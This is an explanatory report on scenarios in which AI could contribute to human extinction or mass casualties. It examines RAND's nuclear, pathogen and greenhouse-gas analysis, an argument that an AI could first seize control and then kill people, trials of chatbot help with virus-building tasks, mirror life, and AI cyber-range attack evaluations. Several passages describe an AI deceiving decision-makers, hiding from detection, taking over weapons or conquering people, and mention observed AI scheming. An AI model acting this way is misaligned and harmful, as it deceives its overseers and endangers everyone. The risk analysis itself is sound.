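An AI could try to make the nuclear winter worse by choosing the targets with the most fuel. Vermeer says that even then the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. He gives no masses, but the gap is probably large. In 2017, Charles Bardeen and colleagues simulated the aftermath of that impact, using 15,000 Tg of soot as their main case and testing amounts from 750 to 35,000 Tg. The usual figure for a full-scale nuclear war is 150 Tg. Even if that were nine times too low, the war would produce 1,350 Tg, less than a tenth of the main estimate for the impact.

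This comparison shows that 150 Tg of soot would fall well short of an event that some scholars think people could survive, but it does not show that people would survive 150 Tg. It is useful because it doesn't require knowing how much fuel a city holds or how high its smoke would rise.

The third limit concerns radioactive fallout on farmland. The world has about 48 million square kilometres of agricultural land, including pasture, so 12,000 warheads would each have to contaminate about 4,000 square kilometres to cover it all. The largest American test, the 15-megaton Castle Bravo explosion of 1954, dangerously contaminated about 18,000 square kilometres, or 1,200 per megaton. Most warheads today yield well under a megaton. At the same rate, a 300-kiloton warhead would contaminate about 360 square kilometres, less than a tenth of the area needed. Fallout also fades quickly at first. After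 two weeks, its radiation is roughly a thousandth as intense as it was one hour after the explosion, though some longer-lived contamination remains in the soil.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the researchers' report as concluding that they "could find no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction". This conclusion is limited to existing constraints, which could change. In a discussion of the online essay *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, its author accepted that larger arsenals or new kinds of weapon could make extinction much more likely, and noted that the world once had more than 70,000 warheads.

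Other experts use stronger language. The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health listed nuclear war and the malicious use of AI as the only two of 17 threats with "extinction potential" this century, though it considered both unlikely. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* reports that the commission pointed to famine far from the fighting in a nuclear war. Famine could kill billions, but that doesn't explain how the last few million people would die, which is what RAND's argument is about.

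### How AI could make nuclear war more likely

The limits on damage are the same whoever starts the war, but AI could make such a war more likely. The RAND researchers considered three ways this might happen. A government could deliberately give AI a role in decisions about nuclear weapons. An AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, either with propaganda that convinces them a strike is necessary or with false technical data. Or it could gain unauthorised control of the weapons, which the researchers thought would most likely happen through computer networks.

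The RAND researchers judged that AI could not cause the use of nuclear weapons "at present", because of strict safeguards in the command systems. The Los Angeles Times reports that they thought this could change if governments brought AI into the chain of decisions or if an AI broke into it.

People have already come close to launching nuclear weapons on false data without any AI to deceive them. On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was watching for American missiles from a bunker outside Moscow when a siren went off and the word "Launch" appeared on his screen. He correctly judged it a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as missiles (World Economic Forum, 2018). The Lancet Commission counted 21 nuclear close calls between 1948 and 2010. It is hard to know whether an AI in Petrov's place would have done better, because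 there are too few real alarms to test it on.

Military AI could also start a war without deceiving anyone or taking control of a weapon. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side believing that it could strike back after a surprise attack, so countries hide some of their missiles on submarines and mobile launchers. If AI could analyze data from satellites, drones and other sensors quickly enough to find those missiles, an enemy might be able to destroy them in a first strike. A government that feared this could decide to launch at the first warning, which would make false alarms much more dangerous.

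RAND researchers made this argument in 2018. As a summary from the Genetic Literacy Project explains, the effect can occur even if the tracking system does not work, as long as a country believes it might lose its ability to strike back. The effect is hard to measure because it depends on what leaders believe about their enemies' technology during a crisis. The link is plausible, but it rests on strategic reasoning and a few historical incidents.

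### Disease and the arithmetic of survivors

The size of an arsenal does not limit how many people a disease could kill, because a disease can spread by itself. The RAND researchers looked instead at how many people would have to survive for humanity to recover, which Vermeer puts at a few thousand.

In a world of 8 billion people, a pathogen that killed 99.99% would leave 800,000 alive. To leave only 3,000, it would have to kill about 99.99996%, or all but one person in every 2.7 million.

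| Share of people killed | Survivors out of 8 billion |
|---|---|
| 99% | 80 million |
| 99.99% | 800,000 |
| 99.999% | 80,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 |
| 99.99996% | about 3,000 |

These percentages refer to the whole population. A disease can only kill the people it infects:

share killed = share infected × share of infected people who die

If a pathogen killed everyone it infected but missed 1% of the population, 80 million people would survive. Whether an extremely lethal disease could cause extinction therefore depends much more on how many people it reaches than on a slight increase in its lethality.

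Isolation has protected a population from a pandemic before. In 1918, the governor of American Samoa imposed a strict quarantine on ships, and nobody there died of influenza. Nearby Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its people. American Samoa had around 8,000 inhabitants, more than the few thousand Vermeer thinks would be enough for humanity to recover. A more lethal disease would also give people a stronger reason to isolate themselves.

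Vermeer nevertheless thinks that engineered pathogens could probably reach a lethality of nearly 100%, and that an AI could help them spread quickly around the world. But the AI would also have to infect or otherwise kill communities that had isolated themselves, which he sees as the main obstacle. According to The Sociable, the researchers thought an AI would need either human help or generally capable robots to act in the physical world. Most of its human helpers would be dead by the time it had to hunt for survivors.

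The number of survivors alone can also understate the risk of extinction. Three thousand people on one island could marry, farm and teach their children, but the same number scattered in small groups across several continents might never meet. The RAND researchers acknowledged that a population large enough to recover could still die out, because it would be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe. They also noted that someone determined to cause extinction might combine several methods, so that no single one had to kill nearly everyone.

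The RAND researchers could not determine whether the pathogen scenario was a likely extinction risk, but wrote that they "cannot rule out the possibility". In Scientific American, Vermeer is more definite and calls pandemics "a plausible extinction threat". Both statements depend on the survivor arithmetic and on a judgement about what engineered pathogens could do. Vermeer's article gives no measurements to support that judgement.

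### Checking the claim about greenhouse gases

The RAND researchers did not think an AI could kill everyone by speeding up ordinary climate change, because people would move to places that remained habitable, even if that meant the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that "a few hundred megatons" of them would leave nowhere on Earth where people could live. A megaton is a million tons, and he points out that the total is less than the mass of plastic people produce each year.

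His article does not include the calculation, but published figures allow a rough check. Sulphur hexafluoride is, ton for ton, one of the strongest greenhouse gases. The atmosphere weighs about 5.1 million billion tons, and a sulphur hexafluoride molecule is about five times as heavy as the average air molecule. Raising the gas's concentration by one part per billion would therefore take about 26 million tons.

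The other values come from the 2021 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science. Each part per billion of sulphur hexafluoride traps about 0.57 watts of extra heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, a figure called its *radiative efficiency*. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere traps about 3.9 watts per square metre, and the IPCC's best estimate is that this would eventually warm the planet by 3 °C. This second figure is the *climate sensitivity*. Dividing 3 by 3.9 gives about 0.76 °C of warming for each extra watt, so:

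warming in °C = (millions of tons of gas ÷ 26) × 0.57 × 0.76

The table also gives results for a climate sensitivity of 5 °C, the top of the range that the IPCC considers very likely.

| Gas released (millions of tons) | Extra heat (watts per square metre) | Warming at a sensitivity of 3 °C | Warming at a sensitivity of 5 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.4 | 3.3 °C | 5.6 °C |
| 400 | 8.8 | 6.7 °C | 11 °C |
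| 1,200 | 26 | 20 °C | 33 °C |

People make more than 400 million tons of plastic a year, so 400 million tons is about the most that Vermeer's comparison allows. At the IPCC's best estimate of sensitivity, that amount would warm the planet by nearly 7 °C. This would be a catastrophe, but it would not make the whole Earth uninhabitable. Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated in 2010 that some regions would start to become too hot and humid for people to survive at about 7 °C of warming. At 11 to 12 °C, these regions would include the places where most people now live. Even then, people could live near the poles, since midsummer temperatures on the coast of Antarctica are around freezing today.

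Nobody knows exactly how much warming would leave no refuge. If the threshold is 20 °C, a rough and probably low estimate, reaching it would take about 1.2 billion tons of gas by this calculation, three times the upper end of Vermeer's range.

The calculation could overstate or understate the warming. It assumes that every extra ton traps as much heat as the last, which is true only for small amounts. At 15 parts per billion, more than a thousand times today's concentration, sulphur hexafluoride would already absorb much of the heat at its strongest wavelengths, so adding more would have less effect. The table therefore exaggerates the warming from a single gas. But the climate may become more sensitive as it warms, and large changes in clouds could add to the heating. The IPCC's figures apply to a planet fairly close to today's and are a poor guide to one that is 20 °C hotter.

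Vermeer's claim is therefore roughly right as an order of magnitude, but with standard values, a few hundred million tons would probably not be enough. His broader point is better supported. Industrial quantities of these gases could heat the planet far beyond anything people have experienced, and the warming would last for many centuries.

This scenario came closest to refuting the RAND hypothesis. According to The Sociable, the researchers wrote that it "does present a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but added that "it is unclear how AI might be instrumental in causing this effect". Extinction might be physically possible this way without AI playing any particular part, so the scenario did not establish a conclusive threat from AI or refute the hypothesis.

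### Four things an AI would need

From the three scenarios, the researchers drew up a list of what an AI would need to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- the ability to work with key *cyber-physical systems*, meaning computers that control machinery, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection
- the ability to survive and keep operating without people to maintain it

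Vermeer writes that the attempt would fail if the AI lacked any one of these. He also thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to, and notes that researchers have already observed AI systems scheming and deceiving.

The objective may be easier to satisfy than it sounds, because an AI would not have to value extinction for its own sake. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, retold in the Los Angeles Times, an advanced AI with the goal of making as many paper clips as possible eventually turns the whole Earth into paper clip factories. Removing people becomes a step towards that goal because they are in the way. A person who wanted everyone dead could also directly give an AI the objective of causing extinction.

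How much machinery an AI could control depends partly on how many machines people build and connect to networks. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND researchers warned that millions of robots might be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". They also thought that existing security practices could reduce the risk if people applied them properly, and that the benefits of robots would probably outweigh the dangers in most settings.

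The need to survive without people is the strongest physical constraint on the list, because computers need electricity, cooling and spare parts. It applies most clearly to disease, since the AI would have to keep hunting for isolated communities after the people who ran its power stations had died. It applies less clearly to greenhouse gases. The requirements The Sociable gives for that scenario do not include survival without maintainers, and a gas that lasts for thousands of years would keep warming the planet after the AI had shut down. An AI that did not aim to survive might therefore need only three of the four capabilities, if it could release enough gas before society collapsed.

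### If an AI were already in control

About a month later, the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to reduce such risks, published a reply titled *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objected that the researchers had given no reason why a future AI would limit itself to three methods, and that they were trying to predict the plans of something much more intelligent than themselves.

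Its main criticism was that RAND had asked how an AI could kill everyone directly, though an AI could take control first. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. They show enough force to make resistance seem pointless. The Observatory gives the example of the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which it says killed 1,150 people and was followed by the surrender of a country of 9 million. That is about one death for every 7,800 inhabitants. The same proportion of the world's population today would be about a million people.

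Once in control, an AI could cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan". For example, it could reduce 8 billion people to fewer than 3,000 without releasing a pathogen that killed 99.99996% of them. If each generation were half the size of the one before, the decline would take 22 generations, or roughly six centuries.

The Rotterdam example makes taking control look easier than it was. German troops had been fighting their way into the Netherlands for four days before the bombing, and more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers died in the campaign. Germany then had to keep soldiers, police and officials in the country for five years. People who surrender also usually expect to live, and they might fight much harder if they knew the conqueror meant to kill them all.

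The same occupation also supports part of the Observatory's argument. After the surrender, the occupiers murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews, and Dutch officials and police helped to register and arrest them. Because the occupiers controlled the country, they could commit mass murder with ordinary tools such as population records and trains, but they needed thousands of people to cooperate.

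Taking control would help an AI meet some of RAND's requirements more than others. An AI that nobody could resist would no longer need to hide its actions or move quickly, and isolated communities would have less chance of escaping it. It would still need a reason to cause extinction. It would also need people to maintain its machines until robots could replace them, though it might be able to build those robots if it had centuries to do so. The Observatory's objection is therefore strongest against the idea that extinction would require a single rapid attack.

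A commenter on the reply complained that the Observatory had offered no concrete strategy of its own and had switched the question from whether AI could kill everyone to whether it could take control. The Observatory concedes that its scenario is speculative and that calculations could do little to prove or disprove it. This is the best argument for RAND's narrower scope. Other researchers can check how much farmland fallout could cover, how many people a pathogen would have to kill, and how much heat a ton of gas traps, but they have no comparable calculation for whether people would surrender to an AI. The check on the greenhouse gases suggests that Vermeer's figure is too low, and anyone who disagrees can say which number is wrong.

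The narrower scope also limits what the results imply for policy. Vermeer rejects calls to stop AI development because, he argues, people care a great deal about its benefits and should not give them up for an uncertain danger. The physical calculations do not settle how to weigh those benefits against the risks. They better support his proposals to reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the most powerful greenhouse gases and improve surveillance for pandemics. Each of these would make one of the three scenarios harder for an AI or a person to carry out.

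## Engineered pandemics, from laboratory trials to estimates of deaths

The RAND researchers could not rule out extinction from an engineered pathogen. Other researchers have studied the smaller, more easily tested claim that AI could help somebody start an epidemic that kills thousands or millions of people.

The claim that AI could help someone cause a catastrophic pandemic depends on four conditions. Somebody has to try to make a dangerous pathogen, AI has to improve their chance of success, the pathogen has to spread from person to person, and the epidemic has to kill a certain number of people. Death tolls are the best documented, because records of epidemics go back centuries. Researchers have begun to measure how much AI helps in controlled trials. The evidence on who tries comes from a short and patchy record of past attacks. Almost no public data exists on whether a pathogen someone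 built would spread, since no terrorist has ever caused an epidemic.

Experts at a January 2026 meeting convened by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) described two ways AI could make an attack more likely. General chatbots could give more people the knowledge they need, and specialised biology software could let experts do more. Most measurements so far concern chatbots and beginners.

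### Who has tried

Luca Righetti works at GovAI, a non-profit that studies how to govern AI. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), he tried to quantify every link for "lone wolf" attackers, which he defines as up to five people who act without direction from a terrorist organisation or a state.

Righetti cites a count of nine deaths from terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019, five of them from the anthrax letters of 2001. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried several times to produce biological agents before it gave up and made a nerve gas instead. He estimates that roughly two people in the past 30 years had a science degree and might have tried to start an epidemic if they had known how.

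The public record may leave out most attempts. It includes about eight American cases this century involving ricin, a poison from castor beans, but some of the experts Righetti interviewed thought the true number was more than ten a year. Motives can also change. Most terrorists want attention for a cause, and a contagious disease would kill their own supporters too, but an extremist acting alone may have few supporters to worry about.

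AI companies can now directly observe some worrying uses of their models. In October 2026, the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao reported in *AI让生物武器更易研发* that Anthropic had disclosed five cases in which people used its models for work that could support biological weapons. The users were researchers outside the United States, and Anthropic banned their accounts. These cases can't be used to estimate how many people want to cause an epidemic, because harmful and ordinary research can look much the same. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has ever started a biological weapons project on its own.

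### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

The best evidence on whether AI helps beginners comes from a randomised trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. They assigned 77 to use the internet and the latest chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI.

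The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff taught them laboratory safety but no science, and the people who assessed the results did not know who had used AI. The chatbots ran without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

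The main outcome was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, though the difference was just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

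After the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a beginner 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A value of 1 would mean no effect, so the data are compatible with AI lowering the success rate by about a quarter, leaving it unchanged or more than doubling it. Using the same model, they estimated about an 85% chance that AI helps at all.

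The trial had too few successes to give a clearer answer. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The success rates also don't show how many beginners could build a virus by themselves. The researchers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, simplified some tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into a complete project. All of this made the work easier than it would be in a garage.

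### Why AI helped so little, and whether newer models would help more

Biologists often say that laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, the skill that people learn by doing and struggle to put into words. The trial gives this some support, since participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single chatbot, perhaps because a video can show what a healthy dish of cells looks like.

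But the chatbots often gave participants incorrect advice, according to *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis of the conversations by RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The analysis also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice than those from mid-2025.

If beginners failed because they lacked practical skill, better advice would help them only a little, but if they failed because they followed bad advice, the same trial with 2026 models could have a quite different result. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), also from SecureBio, argues that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is weak protection. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating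 their result as a worst case.

The trial also can't show how much AI helps experts, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask better questions. The evidence about experts is less systematic. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes work at Stanford University and the Arc Institute in which AI designed complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked. This shows what skilled researchers can do with specialised software, but not how much easier such software would make it to create a virus that infects people.

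AI companies test new models for dangerous capabilities and publish their judgements. They compare the models against *thresholds*, levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

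This is compatible with the trial, because Anthropic was describing well-resourced groups and a model about a year newer than most of those the beginners used. But outsiders can't check a company's judgement as easily as a published trial. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* notes that companies often decide the scope of testing themselves, and that some give independent evaluators much better access than others. According to Enikos's summary of a September 2026 *New York Times* analysis, Drew Endy, a biologist at Stanford, considers chatbots' net effect on today's biological risk relatively limited, though this could change as models designed for biology improve.

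### Whether it would spread, and how many would die

Epidemic models depend heavily on the *reproduction number*, the average number of people each infected person infects. If it is 2, one case leads to 1,024 new cases in the tenth round of infection. If it is 0.9, a hundred cases lead to about 35 in the tenth round, and the outbreak dies out. Researchers can estimate this number for a disease that has already spread among people, but for one that hasn't, they have to rely on animal studies. Righetti quotes a 2016 review which found it impossible to predict an exact human value from such studies.

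He estimates a 20% chance that a released virus would cause an epidemic, which he defines as at least 10,000 deaths within three years. He multiplies a 40% chance that any known design could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker would choose the right one, and an 80% chance that the virus would then take hold. The result is 16%, which he rounds up. Readers can't check much of the evidence because it comes from private conversations that he left out for security reasons. In a separate survey that he consulted, experts split into two camps over whether a suitable design exists.

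Researchers have much better data on death tolls. Righetti compared three studies of past epidemics, including one by Marco Marani and colleagues that goes back to 1600. Most epidemics in these records are fairly small, but a few are so large that they mostly determine the average. In most of the estimates, an epidemic kills between 1 million and 4.5 million people on average. Leaving out events that kill more than 100 million reduces this to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. A researcher who wants one typical figure therefore has to decide how much weight to give disasters that happen perhaps once in several centuries.

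Righetti uses an average of 2.5 million deaths, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. Even his upper figure is about half the number killed by COVID-19, roughly 20 million. Ten million deaths would be about one person in 800 worldwide, far below the losses that RAND considered. Natural epidemics may be an imperfect guide to engineered ones, because an attacker might choose the virus that is easiest to make or look for a deadlier one.

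### Turning a test result into expected deaths

Knowing that AI helps 10% more students complete a laboratory task doesn't tell a government how worried to be. Righetti's method converts such a result into deaths by multiplying six numbers:

expected deaths per year = people with the means × laboratory success × practical success × attempts per person per year × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

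"Practical success" is the share of people able to make the virus who would also overcome obstacles outside the laboratory, such as avoiding the police. Some of his tables label this row as the share who are caught or stopped, but his calculation uses the figures as success rates. His summary and results tables also differ slightly on some values, and the table below uses those from the results tables.

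| Before AI help | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Practical success | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| People who could succeed | 20,100 | 52,000 | 52,000 |
| Attempts per million of them per year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Attacks per year | 0.0060 | 0.0016 | 0.0005 |

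The bottom row adds up to about 0.008 attacks a year, or one every 120 years. If each attack has a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, the annual risk of an epidemic is about 0.16%, close to the 0.15% that Righetti reports. Multiplying by 2.5 million deaths per epidemic gives about 4,100 expected deaths a year. This is a long-run average, and in almost every year nobody would die from such an epidemic.

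Righetti's own figure is 2,000, about half as many. He ran 100,000 simulations with randomly chosen inputs and reported the median result. A few simulations with enormous epidemics raise the average but hardly affect the median, which probably explains most of the difference. The average is the more natural choice for a quantity called expected deaths.

He then supposes that a future AI passes two tests. In a laboratory trial, it would raise the share of science graduates who can build a virus from 1% to 11%. It would also help them write attack plans that a panel of security experts would rate as satisfactory. Righetti assumes that such an AI would double the success rate of people with PhDs to 40% and raise everyone else's to 1%. He also assumes that people without PhDs would try twice as often, because success would look more likely.

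With these changes, the annual risk rises to about 1.1% and expected deaths rise to about 28,000 (Righetti's middle result is 14,000). If people did not try more often, expected deaths would be about 17,000. Nearly half of the increase therefore comes from assuming that more people would be motivated to try, or would try more often, which a laboratory trial can't test.

For the trial by Hong and colleagues, a standard approximation puts AI's effect on the main outcome between 10 points worse and 7 points better. A gain of 10 points therefore looks unlikely for mid-2025 models, at least on those tasks and in eight weeks. In the pooled analysis, AI multiplied success on the three central tasks by an estimated 1.32. Applying that factor to everyone without a PhD raises the estimate of 4,100 deaths by only about 8%.

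Doubling the laboratory success of PhDs alone would raise the estimate by about 74%, because they account for roughly three-quarters of the attacks in the table. The trial recruited only beginners, so it provides no evidence about PhDs, who contribute most of the risk before AI help.

### The inputs that matter most

The next table shows how much the estimate of 4,100 deaths changes as one input rises from the bottom to the top of Righetti's range and the others stay fixed. Where he gives separate ranges for the three groups, all three rise together.

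| Input | Expected deaths, low to high | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|
| Practical success | 2,200 to 7,300 | 3 |
| Chance of an epidemic | 2,000 to 8,100 | 4 |
| People with the means | 1,300 to 10,100 | 8 |
| Laboratory success | 850 to 11,200 | 13 |
| Deaths per epidemic | 160 to 16,000 | 100 |
| Attempts per person | 460 to 46,000 | 100 |

The estimated risk varies by a factor of 100 depending on how often people try to cause a pandemic, and by another factor of 100 depending on how many people die. It varies by a factor of 13 depending on laboratory success, which researchers are working hardest to measure. Better trials would still be useful because they measure the part of the risk that AI changes most directly, but most of the uncertainty about the total risk would remain.

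The estimate of attempts is the harder of the two inputs to improve. Righetti started from his two past cases, compared them with other rare crimes such as plots to kill American presidents, and chose a value between the results. Intelligence agencies may have better data, but they can't observe how many people would try if doing so became easier.

Righetti also consulted *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 46 experts and 22 successful forecasters. Eleven reviewers then made their own estimates with his model. Their median rose from 2,000 deaths a year to 8,000 in the scenario with AI help, while his estimate rose from 2,000 to 14,000. The reviewers had read a draft containing his numbers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had made their estimates independently. Their typical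 range spanned a factor of about 10 for the number of capable people, 100 for the chance of an epidemic and 1,000 for deaths.

The scenario leaves out safeguards, such as the new American rules on ordering synthetic DNA reported by Homeland Security Newswire. In the model, if such rules halved the practical success rate everywhere, they would also halve the expected deaths. The model also leaves out larger groups and governments, so Righetti suggests treating his result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI with these abilities.

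### Mirror life, a hazard with no precedent

Researchers can learn little from past epidemics about an organism unlike anything that has ever lived. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right glove. All known life builds its proteins from one form and its DNA from the other. *Mirror life* would reverse both. Chemists can make some mirror molecules, but nobody has made a mirror organism.

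In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless new evidence showed them to be safe. Their paper, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and Belkaid, 2024), appeared with a technical report of about 300 pages. The group included Nobel Prize winners, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*.

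The researchers reasoned from how known organisms defend themselves. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, and enzymes break down proteins that fit them. A mirror bacterium's molecules would be mirror images of the usual ones and would have the wrong shape for both, so it might grow in a body that barely responded to it. In soil and water, the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to infect or digest it. McCarty and Moorhouse's *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* summarises the report's claims that such organisms could spread around the world, fatally infect people and drive vulnerable plants and animals to extinction.

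Most food would have the wrong shape for a mirror bacterium, but some nutrients have no left or right form. According to the report, either kind of bacterium could use these, so a mirror bacterium would not necessarily starve. The report also considered releasing mirror viruses to attack the bacteria. Micah Hanks of the news site The Debrief writes that, according to the report, this might reduce the population but "would have little realistic prospect of averting these large and irreversible harms".

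Some of these steps are well supported. For example, chemists can mix mirror proteins with ordinary enzymes and see how slowly the proteins break down. But researchers have to infer from many such facts whether a whole mirror bacterium would thrive in a forest or a lung, because testing this directly would mean making one. The biologists looked for natural barriers that would reliably stop the organism and did not find enough of them. They have no single ratio to calculate, as the physicists who studied the ignition of the atmosphere did.

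Critics have mostly questioned how urgent the problem is and what to do about it. Some scientists think mirror organisms are a distant prospect and that too many questions remain open to judge the danger. Jack Szostak, who co-wrote the warning, agrees that a mirror organism is probably a long way off. *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives estimates of 10 to 50 years, depending on how many of the remaining steps prove difficult. Scientists also disagree about which research to restrict, since mirror molecules could be useful as medicines that the body breaks down slowly.

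The scientists who issued the warning planned meetings in Paris, Manchester and Singapore during 2025 to examine their findings and discuss how to prevent the risk. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reviewed the steps taken in the year after the warning. The long lead time gives researchers a chance to test each link with individual mirror molecules, which can't reproduce, before anyone can build a living cell from them.

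## Attacks on power grids and other infrastructure

A cyberattack could kill people on a large scale only by cutting them off from things they need, such as water and food. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of how well different regions could withstand a global catastrophe, describes a long blackout as the most likely way for a continent or the whole world to lose its infrastructure and industry, because almost all of it depends on electricity.

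In this causal chain, an AI breaks into a power company's computer network, or helps someone do it. The attacker then takes control of the equipment that delivers power and uses it to cause an outage. If the outage covers a large enough area for long enough, water, fuel and fertiliser run short, harvests shrink, and people go hungry. Researchers have tested how well AI systems break into networks and have estimated how much farmers could grow without electricity. The spread from a local blackout to a global one, which lies between those two steps, is the hardest part of the chain to support.

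### Breaking into a simulated network

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tests AI models on *cyber ranges*, which are simulated computer networks for practice attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps ending in the theft of data from a protected database. The institute estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete all the steps.

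Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. In May 2026, the Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

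The newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes this range as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs machinery, so it is more relevant to power grids than data theft is. The earlier version failed on Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so its failure is little evidence of how well it could handle industrial equipment.

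Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A model that succeeds 3 times out of 10 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

Both ranges are also easier to attack than a well-run power company. The AI starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. Nobody defends the network, and actions that would set off an alarm don't count against the AI. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks, but the institute could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

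The missing defenders could matter a lot, depending on how often they would detect an attack. If an AI could complete all 32 steps, but at each step there was a 5% chance that somebody noticed and shut it out, it would finish only 19% of the time (0.95^32). With a 1% chance per step, it would finish 72% of the time. Researchers would need to test models on defended networks to know which figure is closer, and the institute is building ranges with active defences. Some real networks are also poorly defended, and AI agents broke into several organisations in 2026.

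These results may soon be out of date. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that leading models could complete 80% of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 have since done better than that trend predicted. The longest task in the institute's test set takes an expert about 12 hours, and the best models now complete nearly all the long tasks, so the institute can no longer measure the models' limits well.

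### Turning test scores into expected losses

A power company can't tell from a test score how much damage to expect. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to make that conversion. Many of them work at SaferAI, a non-profit that develops ways to measure AI risks. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur email fraud to espionage by governments, including two attacks on American electricity companies. Their basic formula resembles the one Righetti used for bioterrorism:

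expected loss per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack

To estimate an attack's chance of success, the researchers divide it into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 types of activity, such as gaining entry to a network. They keep only the steps where failure would stop the attack. They then estimate the chance of succeeding at each step if the previous one has succeeded, and multiply these chances together. They first use past attacks and expert review to estimate every number for attackers who get no useful help from AI.

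They then estimate how much AI would change each number, using test tasks from Cybench, a collection of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, a collection of real software flaws that people had reported for rewards. The researchers rank the tasks by difficulty and ask experts how likely attackers would be to succeed at a step if their AI could solve a given task and every easier one. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies within that range. The experts then discuss their answers and estimate again.

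The ranking assumes that an AI that can solve a hard task can also solve the easier ones, which is often untrue. On BountyBench, the best AI the researchers had results for had solved five tasks, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 out of 47 from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks of the 14 easiest tasks add up to 105, so the researchers treated the AI as able to solve those 14, though it had solved only two of them.

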